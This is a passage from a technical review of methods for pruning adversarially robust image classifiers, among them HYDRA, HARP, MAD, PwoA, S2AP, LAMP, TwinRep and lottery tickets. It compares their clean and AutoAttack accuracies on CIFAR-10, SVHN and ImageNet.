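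The product $\theta_i g_i$ estimates how much the loss would change if the program switched weight $i$ on. When the product is negative, the weight helps the network resist the attack, and its score rises. Magnitude pruning ignores this product, which is the first term of the formula for $\Delta L_i$, while HYDRA sums it over thousands of batches. After 20 epochs, the program fixes the mask and fine-tunes the surviving weights adversarially, starting from their original values.

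Suppose a neuron has six inputs and half of its weights must be removed. We use six inputs because the factor $\sqrt{6/n_l}$ is then one. The table uses a learning rate of 0.1 and invented gradients, which for simplicity stay the same over four updates.

| Weight | Starting score | Gradient $g_i$ | Score after four updates | Magnitude pruning | Learned scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.000 | −0.2 | 1.064 | keep | keep |
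| −0.60 | 0.750 | 0.5 | 0.870 | keep | keep |
| 0.50 | 0.625 | 1.0 | 0.425 | keep | remove |
| −0.30 | 0.375 | −0.1 | 0.363 | remove | remove |
| 0.20 | 0.250 | −3.0 | 0.490 | remove | keep |
| −0.10 | 0.125 | 0.4 | 0.141 | remove | remove |

The weight of 0.50 increases the loss under attack, so its score falls by 0.05 at each update. The weight of 0.20 would reduce the loss if it were included, so its score rises by 0.06. At the fourth update, the 0.20 weight replaces the 0.50 weight, leaving the neuron with weights 0.80, −0.60 and 0.20.

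The masks Sehwag and colleagues found with HYDRA show the same pattern on a larger scale. At 99% sparsity, their VGG16 kept many fairly small weights and lost some larger ones. HYDRA still removed nearly all the weights very close to zero, so the learned mask departs only partly from the magnitude rule.

### How much the learned scores gain

The next table gives clean accuracy and robust accuracy against 50-step PGD for VGG16 on CIFAR-10. Before pruning, these were 82.7% and 51.9%. The last row gives the results when the scores started at random values drawn with Xavier-normal, a standard initialization method.

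| Method | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity | 99% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude pruning | 78.8/47.7 | 76.7/45.2 | 63.2/34.1 |
| HYDRA | 80.5/49.5 | 78.9/48.7 | 73.2/41.7 |
| HYDRA with random starting scores | 74.8/45.2 | 72.5/42.3 | 65.4/36.8 |

At 99% sparsity, HYDRA's learned scores gave 10.0 points more clean accuracy and 7.6 points more robust accuracy than magnitude pruning. The gain was largest on SVHN, where VGG16 had a clean/robust accuracy of 84.3/46.8% with HYDRA and 50.4/29.0% with magnitude pruning. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 fell from 60.2/32.0% before pruning to 31.5/13.0% with HYDRA and 24.8/9.8% with magnitude pruning. Spreading magnitude pruning over 20 rounds did not close the gap, as robust accuracy on ImageNet was 8.4%.

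Later tests by other teams agree about 99% sparsity but not about 90%. Piras and colleagues pruned VGG16 networks without the extra images and tested them with AutoAttack. At 99%, HYDRA scored 35.56% and magnitude pruning 27.52%, a gap of 8.0 points. At 90%, the gap was 8.3 points, compared with 1.8 in the table above. *Masking Adversarial Damage* (Lee, Kim and Ro, 2022) reports a gap of only 1.1 points for the same architecture at 90%, also under AutoAttack. The training recipe therefore seems to affect the comparison more than the pruning rule does at moderate sparsity.

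Learned scores have a smaller advantage over ADMM. Sehwag and colleagues used both methods to prune a VGG16 that Ye's team had trained (79.4/44.2), with the same adversarial training for each.

| Method | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity | 99% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ADMM | 76.3/44.4 | 72.9/43.6 | 55.2/34.1 |
| HYDRA | 76.6/45.1 | 74.0/44.7 | 59.9/37.9 |

The differences at 90% and 95% are about a point. In the benchmark of Piras and colleagues, the two methods were within half a point on ResNet-18 at these sparsities (43.68% for ADMM and 43.34% for HYDRA at 90%). HYDRA led by 1.6 points at 99%, but its dense starting network was 2.5 points more robust. HYDRA takes less compute, however, because it needs 20 epochs to find a mask, while the ADMM runs used 100.

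HYDRA's gains over magnitude pruning are also smaller for pruning whole filters. When Sehwag and colleagues removed half the filters of VGG16, robust accuracy fell from about 51% to 38.0% with HYDRA's learned scores and 34.7% with magnitude pruning. When they removed 90%, neither method reached 17%.

### What the starting scores contribute

The learning procedure alone does not explain HYDRA's results. Sehwag and colleagues tried four random methods for setting the starting scores, and all of them did worse than plain magnitude pruning at 90% and 95% sparsity, by 2.5 to 3.1 points of robust accuracy. Twenty epochs of learning were not enough to recover the information in the sizes of the trained weights.

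At 99% sparsity the order changed, and random starting scores beat magnitude pruning by 2.3 to 2.7 points because the magnitude mask is poor at this sparsity. Starting the search from the magnitude mask was better still, by about five points. The scores thus seem mainly to repair the magnitude mask, which needs more repair as sparsity increases.

Sehwag and colleagues traced the difference to the gradients, which were larger throughout the search when the scores started in proportion to the weights. The factor $\sqrt{6/n_l}$ also helped. At 99% sparsity, before fine-tuning, the VGG16 reached 66.8/35.8 with it and 57.9/31.6 without it. The update $\eta\,\theta_i g_i$ does not depend on the size of the score, so smaller starting scores let each update change the ranking more. In a VGG16 layer whose filters have 3 × 3 × 512 = 4,608 inputs, the factor is about 0.036, so an update of a given size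 is about 28 times larger relative to the scores than it would be with scores between −1 and 1. The exact constant matters less. Replacing the 6 with other values from 2 to 14 gave robust accuracies between 33.2% and 35.7%.

The search needs little time but a fair amount of data. Five epochs were enough for a large gain over magnitude pruning. With only a few images, the learned mask was hardly better than the magnitude mask, but robust accuracy began to improve clearly once the search used about 5,000 images, a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training set.

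### Estimating the damage from second derivatives

Lee and colleagues' method, MAD, uses the second term of the formula for $\Delta L_i$. It follows Optimal Brain Damage, a 1989 technique that removes the weights with the smallest $\tfrac{1}{2}H_{ii}\theta_i^2$. Optimal Brain Damage assumes that the gradient is zero, as it should be after training. Lee and colleagues argue that this assumption fails on adversarial examples, many of which even a robust network misclassifies. But their argument concerns individual images, and the gradient of a fully trained network could still be small when averaged over the training set.

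The method finds, for each adversarial example, a mask $m^*$ with values between 0 and 1 that minimizes the loss on that example. A weight that the mask shrinks a lot was harmful, at least on that image. The method then puts the change $\Delta\theta = -\theta\odot(1-m^*)$ into the second-order formula $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta\theta^\top H\,\Delta\theta$. Unlike Optimal Brain Damage, it includes some interactions between weights, using an approximation of the full Hessian $H$ that takes less computation. It averages the results over the training images, removes the weights with the lowest values, and trains the rest adversarially for 60 epochs.

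Lee and colleagues reported that a VGG-16 pruned with MAD to 90% sparsity on CIFAR-10 had 81.4% clean accuracy and 45.1% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, almost the same as the dense network's 81.3% and 45.9%. HYDRA reached 76.4% and 43.5% in their tests. As a check, they also removed the *highest*-scoring weights, which gave 38.7% robust accuracy, slightly below the 39.7% from removing weights at random. At 99% sparsity, however, removing the highest-scoring weights did better than random removal (30.1% against 28.4%), which is odd if the scores measure importance. Piras and colleagues couldn't reproduce the published results, and their MAD network had 39.80% robust accuracy on VGG-16 at 90% sparsity. Until someone resolves this difference of more than five points, MAD is hard to recommend over HYDRA.

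### Pruning without adversarial examples

All the methods so far attack the network during pruning or fine-tuning, and these attacks take most of the compute. Jian, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning Adversarially Robust Neural Networks without Adversarial Examples*, considered the case where an engineer has downloaded a robust network but lacks the compute for more adversarial training. Their method, PwoA, uses only clean images. The original network acts as the teacher, and its pruned copy is trained to minimize a distillation loss, which measures how far the copy's probabilities are from the original's. ADMM enforces the sparsity in the same three steps as before, but with this loss in place of the adversarial one.

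A second term penalizes layer outputs that depend strongly on the input image and rewards outputs that depend on the label. It measures both dependences with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, a statistic that is close to zero when two quantities are unrelated. A layer that passes on less irrelevant detail from the image should also pass on less of an attacker's perturbation.

Jian and colleagues left out the usual classification loss, which removed nearly all robustness in their experiments. They pruned a wide ResNet with 88.24/52.61 on CIFAR-10 to a quarter of its weights. Training on clean images with the classification loss gave 93.59% clean accuracy and 0.00% under AutoAttack. Matching the original network's probabilities gave 88.69/48.26, and adding the second term gave 88.51/49.03. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, adding the classification loss at full weight to the complete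 method lowered robust accuracy from 26.44% to 0.08%. Training on correct labels for clean images encourages the network to use any feature that predicts the class, including those that an attacker can easily change. Matching the original network's probabilities doesn't encourage this when the original network has learned to ignore such features.

ADMM and HYDRA needed four to seven times as much training time to reach the same robustness in these experiments. The comparison is somewhat unfair to HYDRA, because its fixed adversarial loss didn't match how some of the original networks had been trained.

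Piras and colleagues re-tested the method on a ResNet-18 with 81.30% clean and 49.48% robust accuracy, using AutoAttack to evaluate the pruned networks.

| Sparsity | ResNet-18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 81.30/49.48 | 80.18/45.09 |
| 90% | 83.29/45.35 | 67.50/30.49 |
| 95% | 82.58/41.25 | 65.85/26.39 |
| 99% | 76.33/28.95 | 58.36/15.43 |

On ResNet-18 at 90% sparsity, robust accuracy fell by only four points, and clean accuracy rose. At 99%, robust accuracy fell by more than 20 points, leaving the network no better than one pruned by magnitude and retrained adversarially (30.04%). Most of this loss doesn't show up in clean accuracy. Matching the original network on clean images doesn't directly constrain what happens on perturbed ones, and the match probably carries over less well as the pruned network moves further from the original. The VGG16 results were poor even at 90%, so success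 on one architecture doesn't reliably predict success on another. PwoA is mainly useful for moderate sparsity when adversarial training isn't feasible, and anyone who uses it should run AutoAttack on the result.

### Keeping the mask stable

Selection by learned scores can be unstable near the cutoff. In the six-weight example, the weights 0.50 and 0.20 had scores of 0.475 and 0.430 after three updates, so a few unusual batches could decide which one was kept. A real layer may have hundreds of thousands of scores, many of them close to the cutoff, and small changes in them can switch many weights on or off.

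Piras, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *S2AP*, tried to reduce this sensitivity by looking for scores that still give a low loss after a small change for the worse. They solve

$$\min_s \max_z \; \hat L\big(\theta \odot M(s+z, k)\big) \quad \text{subject to } \|z_l\| \le \gamma\,\|s_l\| \text{ for every layer } l,$$

where $M$ is the top-$k$ mask, $\hat L$ is the loss under attack, and $z$ is a perturbation of the scores. This resembles adversarial training with a second attacker who changes the scores instead of the image.

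At each update, the program attacks the images as usual, then takes one gradient step on $z$, a perturbation of the scores $s$, in the direction that *raises* the loss. It scales $z$ back in any layer where $z$ exceeds the limit. It then updates the scores using the gradient at $s+z$ and removes $z$. At the end, it keeps the scores that gave the lowest loss. The limit $\gamma$ was between 0.001 and 0.0075, so $z$ is at most 0.75% of the size of a layer's scores. The first five of the 20 epochs run without $z$.

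S2AP can be added to any method that learns scores. The team tested it with HYDRA and with HARP, a related method that also learns how many weights each layer should keep. The next table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack after fine-tuning, with standard deviations.

| Network | Sparsity | HYDRA | HYDRA + S2AP | HARP | HARP + S2AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80% | 47.55 ± 0.81 | 48.30 ± 0.91 | 48.86 ± 0.16 | 50.10 ± 0.21 |
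| | 90% | 46.76 ± 1.34 | 47.27 ± 1.09 | 49.47 ± 0.24 | 50.34 ± 0.33 |
| | 95% | 42.95 ± 1.38 | 44.21 ± 0.92 | 48.29 ± 0.44 | 49.50 ± 0.46 |
| | 99% | 36.10 ± 1.41 | 37.24 ± 1.20 | 42.24 ± 0.13 | 42.98 ± 0.39 |
| VGG16 | 80% | 44.63 ± 0.09 | 44.95 ± 0.12 | 45.20 ± 0.69 | 45.93 ± 0.34 |
| | 90% | 43.07 ± 0.23 | 43.57 ± 0.06 | 45.53 ± 0.47 | 46.26 ± 0.41 |
| | 95% | 40.75 ± 0.72 | 41.48 ± 0.83 | 44.74 ± 0.23 | 45.67 ± 0.11 |
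| | 99% | 33.24 ± 1.44 | 34.09 ± 1.04 | 41.38 ± 0.88 | 42.04 ± 0.36 |
| WRN-28-4 | 80% | 50.17 ± 0.68 | 50.79 ± 0.47 | 50.08 ± 0.67 | 51.28 ± 0.74 |
| | 90% | 50.17 ± 0.35 | 50.40 ± 0.67 | 50.52 ± 0.51 | 51.83 ± 0.71 |
| | 95% | 49.22 ± 0.21 | 49.40 ± 0.78 | 50.57 ± 0.76 | 51.04 ± 0.58 |
| | 99% | 42.28 ± 0.58 | 42.01 ± 0.64 | 44.68 ± 0.82 | 44.93 ± 0.27 |

S2AP added 0.6 points on average with HYDRA and 0.9 with HARP. With HYDRA, the gain was larger than both standard deviations in only two of the twelve rows, VGG16 at 80% and 90%, and WRN-28-4 at 99% did slightly worse with S2AP. With HARP, the gain was larger than both standard deviations in nine rows, all except VGG16 at 99% and WRN-28-4 at 95% and 99%. S2AP did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons, which would be very unlikely if it had no effect, so the gain is probably real but small.

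The gain on ImageNet was clearer. S2AP raised HYDRA's robust accuracy for a ResNet-50 at 90% sparsity from 20.13 ± 0.33 to 24.23 ± 1.17, and the gain exceeded both standard deviations in all eight ImageNet comparisons. The SVHN results varied far more than expected from their standard deviations. For WRN-28-4, S2AP raised HYDRA's result by 11.2 points at 99% sparsity but lowered it by 5.1 points at 95%.

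These figures don't isolate the effect of the mask, because S2AP networks also get fine-tuning that perturbs the weights in a similar way, which can improve robustness even without pruning. The team therefore also measured the masks before fine-tuning, when the differences on VGG16 were much larger. At 99% sparsity, HYDRA's mask scored 20.54 ± 1.68 and the S2AP mask 29.67 ± 1.49. Fine-tuning cut this nine-point lead to less than one point. On ResNet-18 and WRN-28-4, the S2AP masks were mostly better by less than two points even before fine-tuning.

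The team's explanation is that S2AP makes the mask more stable. With S2AP, fewer mask entries generally differed from the first mask of the search. Stability alone can't be the goal, though, since a mask that never changed would be no better than its starting point. Perturbing the scores during the search seems better than perturbing the weights. On ResNet-18 at 80% sparsity, HYDRA's mask before fine-tuning scored 46.12% with perturbed weights, 48.56% with no perturbation and 48.98% with perturbed scores.

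S2AP lengthened the mask search for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 3.27 to 3.96 hours on one GPU, a small increase compared with the 200 epochs of training before and after it. Fine-tuning removes most of the difference between masks, so the extra time is most useful when little compute is left for fine-tuning, or when the network is very sparse and its first mask is poor.

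## Choosing how much to remove from each layer

HYDRA and Ye and colleagues' ADMM method usually remove the same share of every layer, but the layers of a network differ in size. The first convolution of VGG16 has 64 filters with 27 weights each, or 1,728 weights. Each of its largest layers has 512 × 512 × 3 × 3 weights, about 2.36 million. With 99% sparsity in every layer, the first convolution keeps about 17 weights and a large layer keeps about 23,600.

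With only 17 weights left in the first layer, at least 47 of its 64 filters lose all their weights and output the same value for every image, so the later layers receive information about the image through at most 17 filters. VGG16 keeps about 153,000 weights at this sparsity, and leaving the first layer unpruned would use only 1.1% of them.

*Holistic Adversarially Robust Pruning* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2023) reports that BCS-P, a method for training sparse networks, ended up with nearly equal sparsity across layers even though it can give each layer a different one. At 99.9% sparsity it left two weights in the first layer of VGG16, and the network scored 10% on CIFAR-10, which is chance level. When BCS-P started from unequal sparsities instead, the network reached 43.77% clean accuracy and 30.34% under ten-step PGD.

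Over-pruning a layer may also harm robustness more directly. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025) note in *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number* that heavily pruned weight matrices tend to be ill-conditioned, meaning they amplify some input changes far more than others. An attacker could exploit the changes that a layer amplifies most.

### Learning a rate for each layer

HARP, the method of Zhao and Wressnegger, extends HYDRA by learning how many weights each layer keeps as well as which ones. It gives each layer $l$ a trainable number $r_l$ that sets the share $a_l$ of weights the layer keeps:

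$$a_l = a_{\min} + (1-a_{\min})\,\mathrm{sigmoid}(r_l), \qquad a_{\min} = 0.1\,a .$$

Here $a$ is the target share of weights kept across the whole network (0.01 for 99% sparsity), and the sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The minimum $a_{\min}$ prevents a layer from being removed completely, but at 99% sparsity it guarantees the first layer of VGG16 only one or two weights, so keeping more there depends on the learning.

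The program trains the numbers $r$ and the importance scores $S$ together by solving

$$\min_{r,S}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta\odot M, x+\delta, y)\Big] + \gamma \,\max\!\left(\frac{\sum_l k_l}{a\,p} - 1,\; 0\right),$$

where $M$ is the mask, $k_l$ is the number of weights kept in layer $l$, and $p$ is the number of weights in the dense network. If the target is 1% and the network currently keeps 3%, the size term equals 2. It is zero at or below the target, so the program gains nothing by removing more weights than necessary.

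The straight-through estimator gives the gradient for $r_l$ as the sum, over the whole layer, of the products $\theta_i g_i$ that HYDRA uses to update individual scores. If the sum is negative, the layer's weights help the network resist the attack, and the layer's share rises. The size term pushes every share down with a force proportional to the number of weights in the layer. One of VGG16's largest layers has about 1,365 times as many weights as the first convolution, so the force on its share is that many times as strong. Small layers therefore stay fairly dense unless their weights are useless.

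The coefficient $\gamma$ changes during the 20 epochs of pruning. When Zhao and Wressnegger pruned VGG16 to 99% sparsity, every layer started with 10% of its weights, and $\gamma$ was small, so the program mainly optimized robustness. They then raised $\gamma$ in steps of 0.01, which shrank the network and increased its loss under attack. The network reached the target size at $\gamma = 0.11$. They held $\gamma$ fixed while the program improved robustness at that size, then fine-tuned the network for 100 epochs. At 99.9% sparsity, steps of 0.001 were too small to bring the network down to the target size.

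Zhao and Wressnegger also tested the two parts of the method separately. In one version, they trained only the rates and kept the largest weights in each layer. In the other, they trained only the scores and used equal sparsity in every layer. The table shows clean accuracy and accuracy under ten-step PGD on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Sparsity | Rates only | Scores only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
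| ResNet-18 | 99% | 76.39/46.64 | 72.05/43.69 | 80.25/50.36 |
| ResNet-18 | 99.9% | 41.66/27.54 | 57.66/35.92 | 63.99/39.39 |
| VGG16 | 99% | 76.17/46.74 | 65.09/39.80 | 78.50/48.71 |
| VGG16 | 99.9% | 36.76/28.02 | 50.33/34.03 | 59.13/37.36 |

Learning both the pruning rates and the scores gave the best results in every case. At 99% sparsity, learning only the rates beat learning only the scores by 3.0 points of robust accuracy on ResNet-18 and 6.9 on VGG16. At 99.9%, learning only the scores did better, but this result is doubtful because HYDRA, which also learns scores with equal sparsity in every layer, did much worse in the same paper. It reached only 26.33% on ResNet-18 and 20.58% on VGG16 at 99.9%, 9.6 and 13.5 points below the "scores only" figures. The ablation also contains at least one clear error, since it lists identical ResNet-18 results at both sparsities for two other kinds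 of adversarial training.

The results for the complete method, HARP, are more solid. Under AutoAttack, its ResNet-18 pruned to 99% scored 45.58 ± 0.27%, about the same as the dense network's 45.30%, while HYDRA reached 40.89% and ADMM 37.64%. At 99.9% sparsity, which leaves a ResNet-18 with about 11,000 weights, HARP scored 34.32%, HYDRA 23.97% and ADMM 18.80%. Ye and colleagues' narrowest ResNet has roughly four times as many weights, but it scored 57.16/34.40 when they trained it from scratch, compared with 63.80/39.26 for HARP under the same kind of attack. Part of that gap may come from the training recipe.

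### A formula for the rates

Rates can also come from a formula that needs no training. The obvious candidate is to rank all the weights in the network together and remove the smallest, but this can empty a layer whose weights happen to be small. Lee, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Layer-adaptive sparsity for the Magnitude-based Pruning*, proposed a correction called LAMP. It sorts the weights of each layer by size and gives weight $u$ the score

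$$\mathrm{score}(u) = \frac{\theta_u^2}{\sum_{v \ge u} \theta_v^2},$$

where the sum covers the weight itself and all larger weights in the same layer. The program then removes the lowest scores across the whole network.

The formula comes from a bound on how much the network's output can change. For a network with ReLU activations, removing weight $u$ from layer $i$ changes the output by at most

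$$\frac{|\theta_u|}{\|W_i\|_F}\prod_j \|W_j\|_F ,$$

for inputs of length one, where $\|W_j\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared weights in layer $j$. The product is the same whichever layer loses a weight, so only the fraction matters. LAMP squares the fraction and counts only the weights that are still there when $u$ is next in line for removal.

Suppose one layer has weights 0.2 and 0.3, another has 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and four of the eight weights must be removed. Ranking all eight by magnitude removes 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, which includes every weight in the first layer. Under LAMP, the weight of 0.2 scores 0.04/(0.04 + 0.09) = 0.31, and the weight of 0.3 scores 1, as the largest weight in every layer does. The four smallest weights in the second layer score 0.06, 0.10, 0.16 and 0.25, so LAMP removes those and keeps both weights in the first layer.

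In ordinary training, LAMP kept about 79% of the weights in VGG16's first layer when only 3.52% of all weights remained. It also made gradual pruning almost unnecessary. With 1.15% of the weights left, pruning over many rounds instead of once added 41.62 points of accuracy when every layer had equal sparsity, but only 1.09 points with LAMP.

Zhao and Wressnegger replaced HYDRA's pruning rates for each layer with those from LAMP and left the rest of the method unchanged. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 under ten-step PGD.

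| Network | Sparsity | HYDRA | HYDRA with LAMP rates | HARP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 99% | 75.53/45.84 | 80.16/50.07 | 80.25/50.36 |
| ResNet-18 | 99.9% | 34.55/26.33 | 57.07/35.91 | 63.99/39.39 |
| VGG16 | 99% | 67.33/41.47 | 76.75/47.96 | 78.50/48.71 |
| VGG16 | 99.9% | 23.41/20.58 | 57.93/36.01 | 59.13/37.36 |

At 99% sparsity, the formula accounts for nearly all of HARP's advantage over HYDRA. Learned rates add less than a point there and are clearly better only at 99.9%, mainly on ResNet-18.

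On ImageNet, however, the formula did worse than equal rates. A ResNet-50 that HYDRA pruned to 90% sparsity had 19.76% accuracy under AutoAttack with equal rates and 16.95% with LAMP rates. ERK, a rule that sets the rates from the dimensions of each layer, gave 17.42%, while HARP reached 22.57%. The order was the same at 99% sparsity. LAMP and ERK spread the remaining weights almost evenly over the layers of this network, while HARP kept more in the early layers and the last one. A formula for layer rates therefore needs to be tested against equal rates on the intended dataset.

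### Eleven implementations under one attack

Published methods are hard to compare because each team trained and attacked its networks differently. Piras and colleagues surveyed 26 methods, so to compare them they re-ran the 11 for which they had working code. They pruned ResNet-18 and VGG16 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, removing either 90%, 95% or 99% of individual weights or 50%, 75% or 90% of filters. Ten methods could prune individual weights and four could prune filters, giving 168 networks. They attacked each network with AutoAttack at 8/255 on the full test set.

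The table gives AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the main methods that prune individual weights. FlyingBird removes and restores weights during a single training run. The last two rows come from a separate test in which Piras and colleagues added LAMP to plain magnitude pruning.

| Method | ResNet-18, 90% | 95% | 99% | VGG16, 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlyingBird | 46.49 | 46.10 | 42.02 | 43.95 | 44.47 | 40.49 |
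| HARP | 45.40 | 45.69 | 45.50 | 42.83 | 41.21 | 42.02 |
| HYDRA | 43.34 | 42.45 | 38.80 | 43.81 | 42.61 | 35.56 |
| ADMM | 43.68 | 42.56 | 37.21 | 39.92 | 38.44 | 31.30 |
| TwinRep | 42.93 | 41.47 | 36.10 | 41.84 | 40.81 | 38.49 |
| MAD | 41.10 | 38.96 | 29.26 | 39.80 | 38.10 | 25.90 |
| Magnitude with LAMP | 42.19 | 39.94 | 36.98 | 40.12 | 37.81 | 33.07 |
| Magnitude | 39.69 | 37.57 | 30.04 | 35.54 | 32.47 | 27.52 |

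FlyingBird and HARP were the only methods above 40% at 99% sparsity, and both tune the sparsity of each layer. Piras and colleagues attribute the two methods' lead to this tuning. They conclude that simple methods with flexible pruning rates can often beat elaborate ways of choosing which weights to remove. Magnitude pruning with LAMP does come within two points of ADMM, or beat it, in five of the six columns, using a fraction of the compute.

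The choice of weights matters too, since HYDRA, which prunes every layer at the same rate, beats magnitude pruning with LAMP rates in every column. On ResNet-18 at 99% sparsity, LAMP rates add 6.9 points to magnitude pruning and HYDRA's learned scores add 8.8. HARP learns both rates and scores and adds 15.5 points, roughly the sum of the two gains. The gains on VGG16 are similar, at 5.6, 8.0 and 14.5 points. MAD also lets sparsity vary between layers but ranks near the bottom, though the team could not reproduce its published results.

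The ranking also depends on the networks that each method started from. HARP's dense ResNet-18 scored 49.48%, HYDRA's 46.92% and ADMM's 44.42%. At 90% sparsity, HARP lost 4.1 points from its starting network, HYDRA 3.6 and ADMM only 0.7, so HARP's lead there comes from its better start. At 99% the losses were 4.0, 8.1 and 7.2 points, so HARP's lead comes only partly from its better start. Tuned rates are therefore most valuable at high sparsity, where equal rates remove too much from the small layers. Even then they don't always help, as on SVHN, where a ResNet-18 at 99% sparsity scored 34.42% with HARP and 34.20% with HYDRA.

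Bai, Tabia and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Adaptive Pruning with Module Robustness Sensitivity*, set each layer's pruning rate by measuring how fragile the layer is. They change its weights slightly in the direction that most increases the loss on adversarial examples, and remove fewer channels from layers where the loss increases more. With these rates, ranking channels by magnitude, by LAMP or by estimated effect on the loss gave AutoAttack accuracies within about two points of each other on CIFAR-10. Their absolute figures need an independent check, because they report 55.39% for a pruned VGG16, ten points above the best dense VGG16 in the benchmark, and because the sparsities in their comparison with other methods are identical to their reductions in computation.

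### Removing whole filters

Pruning individual weights leaves a matrix of the original shape with zeros scattered through it. Ordinary hardware still multiplies by the zeros, so the network runs little faster without special software or chips. It takes less space, but the file must also store the positions of the remaining weights. With 32-bit weights and 16-bit positions, a network at 90% sparsity takes 15% of its original space. Removing whole filters doesn't require storing positions, and removing half the filters from every layer cuts both the weights and the multiplications to about a quarter.

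Filter pruning usually reduces robustness more than weight pruning, because removing a whole filter discards useful weights along with useless ones. HYDRA's robust accuracy on VGG16, for example, fell from about 51% to 38.0% with half the filters removed. In the benchmark, most methods did much worse after removing 90% of the filters than after removing 90% of the weights. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10. PwoA prunes without adversarial examples.

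| Method | ResNet-18, weights | ResNet-18, filters | VGG16, weights | VGG16, filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | 45.40 | 41.59 | 42.83 | 35.62 |
| ADMM | 43.68 | 37.30 | 39.92 | 31.79 |
| PwoA | 45.35 | 28.56 | 30.49 | 18.39 |
| TwinRep | 42.93 | 44.30 | 41.84 | 42.14 |

The comparison is only approximate because Piras and colleagues define sparsity over "parameters", which can mean either weights or filters. Two networks with the same nominal sparsity may therefore differ in size.

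TwinRep is the exception. Li, Qiu and colleagues, in *Learning Adversarially Robust Sparse Networks via Weight Reparameterization*, replace each weight during adversarial training with a product of two trainable numbers, $\theta = w_1 w_2$. A gradient step changes each factor in proportion to the other, so for a small learning rate $\eta$ the weight itself changes by about

$$\Delta\theta \approx -\eta\,(w_1^2 + w_2^2)\,g,$$

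where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $\theta$. If both factors are 0.1, the weight is 0.01 and moves only 2% as far as an ordinary weight would. Large weights keep adapting, while small ones tend to stay near zero. After several epochs, the program removes the weights with the smallest products and trains the rest. At the end it multiplies the factors together, so the finished network has no extra parameters.

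For pruning filters, Li and colleagues designed a variant that multiplies each layer's filters $W_2$ by a square matrix $W_1$, giving $\theta = W_1 W_2$. Each filter in $\theta$ is a mixture of all the filters in $W_2$, so the remaining filters can retain information that would otherwise be lost with the pruned ones.

In the benchmark, TwinRep's ResNet-18 scored 45.58% with half the filters removed, 45.21% with 75% removed and 44.30% with 90% removed. Its VGG16 fell only from 43.13% to 42.14% over the same range. With half the filters removed, the VGG16 score is five points above HYDRA's 38.0%, even though TwinRep was tested against a stronger attack and trained without extra images. When single weights were removed instead, Li and colleagues reported that TwinRep's VGG16 scored 42.1% under AutoAttack at 99% sparsity, compared with 37.2% for HYDRA, but on a wide ResNet the two methods scored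 almost the same (42.9% and 42.8%).

Layer rates also affect speed. A weight in the first convolution of VGG16 is used in 1,024 multiplications per CIFAR-10 image, one for each pixel position, while a weight in the last convolutions is used in four. The first layer has about 0.01% of the weights but performs about 0.6% of the multiplications. A network with 99% sparsity and dense early layers therefore needs well over 1% of the original computation, even on hardware that skips zeros. When Zhao and Wressnegger adapted HARP to prune channels, they replaced the count of weights in the size term with an estimate of the computation. Piras and colleagues' comparison at equal sparsity doesn't account for differences in computation.

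For an ordinary processor, TwinRep with filter pruning is the best choice among the methods in the benchmark. At 90% sparsity, its ResNet-18 is 1.1 points behind HARP's unstructured version, and the processor can run its smaller layers directly. HARP makes more sense when storage is the main limit or the hardware can skip zeros, especially at 99% sparsity and above.

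## Finding robust subnetworks before or without training the weights

The pruning methods described so far keep weights that have already been trained. In 2018, Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network with random initial weights contains a small subnetwork that would train just as well on its own. Later work looked for subnetworks that are accurate, and even robust, while their weights are still random.

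### Winning tickets

*Towards Practical Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Adversarial Training* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes the hypothesis that a dense network with random starting weights $\theta_0$ has some sparse mask $m$ for which the network $m \odot \theta_0$, trained alone, learns as fast as the dense network and reaches the same test accuracy. The mask and its starting weights together form a winning ticket. The paper also describes Frankle and Carbin's four-step search for one.

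1. **Initialize.** The program draws the random weights $\theta_0$ and stores a copy.
2. **Train.** It trains the network until the loss stops falling.
3. **Prune.** It removes a fixed share of the remaining weights, starting with those closest to zero.
4. **Reset.** It returns every surviving weight to its stored value in $\theta_0$, then goes back to step 2 until the network is sparse enough.

Suppose a weight starts at 0.05 and reaches 0.40 during training. Magnitude pruning followed by fine-tuning would continue from 0.40, but the lottery ticket procedure resets the weight to 0.05, so training has only helped to choose the mask. The starting values matter too, because the same mask with newly drawn random weights trains to a lower accuracy.

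Searching for the ticket takes much more compute than ordinary training. If each round removes a fifth of the remaining weights, seven rounds leave 21% of the original weights. This requires seven complete training runs, plus an eighth to train the ticket.

### Tickets for adversarial training

*A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2024) reports that ordinary training finds subnetworks, or "tickets", that are accurate but vulnerable to attack. The natural remedy is to use adversarial training both to find the mask and to train the ticket. Piras and colleagues trace this approach to a 2019 paper by Cosentino and colleagues, who pruned by magnitude over several rounds. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Robust Early-Bird Tickets* (2022) defines a robust winning ticket as one that matches the full network's performance and exceeds its robustness under the same training. It looks for such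 tickets early in training.

*Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity* (2020) reports that winning tickets exist under adversarial training and that a few rounds of pruning are enough to find them. These tickets need more capacity than those for ordinary training, which the paper attributes to robust classifiers having more complicated decision boundaries.

Li, Wang and colleagues tried to reduce the computation the search requires. They pruned 80% of the weights in a single round and found that this made a negligible difference compared with pruning over several rounds. They also used a small learning rate in the run that selects the mask (0.01 for VGG-16 instead of the usual 0.1) and raised the rate gradually when training the ticket. They argue that the sparse network then follows nearly the same training path as the dense one, while larger early steps would move the two further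 apart and the mask would no longer suit the weights.

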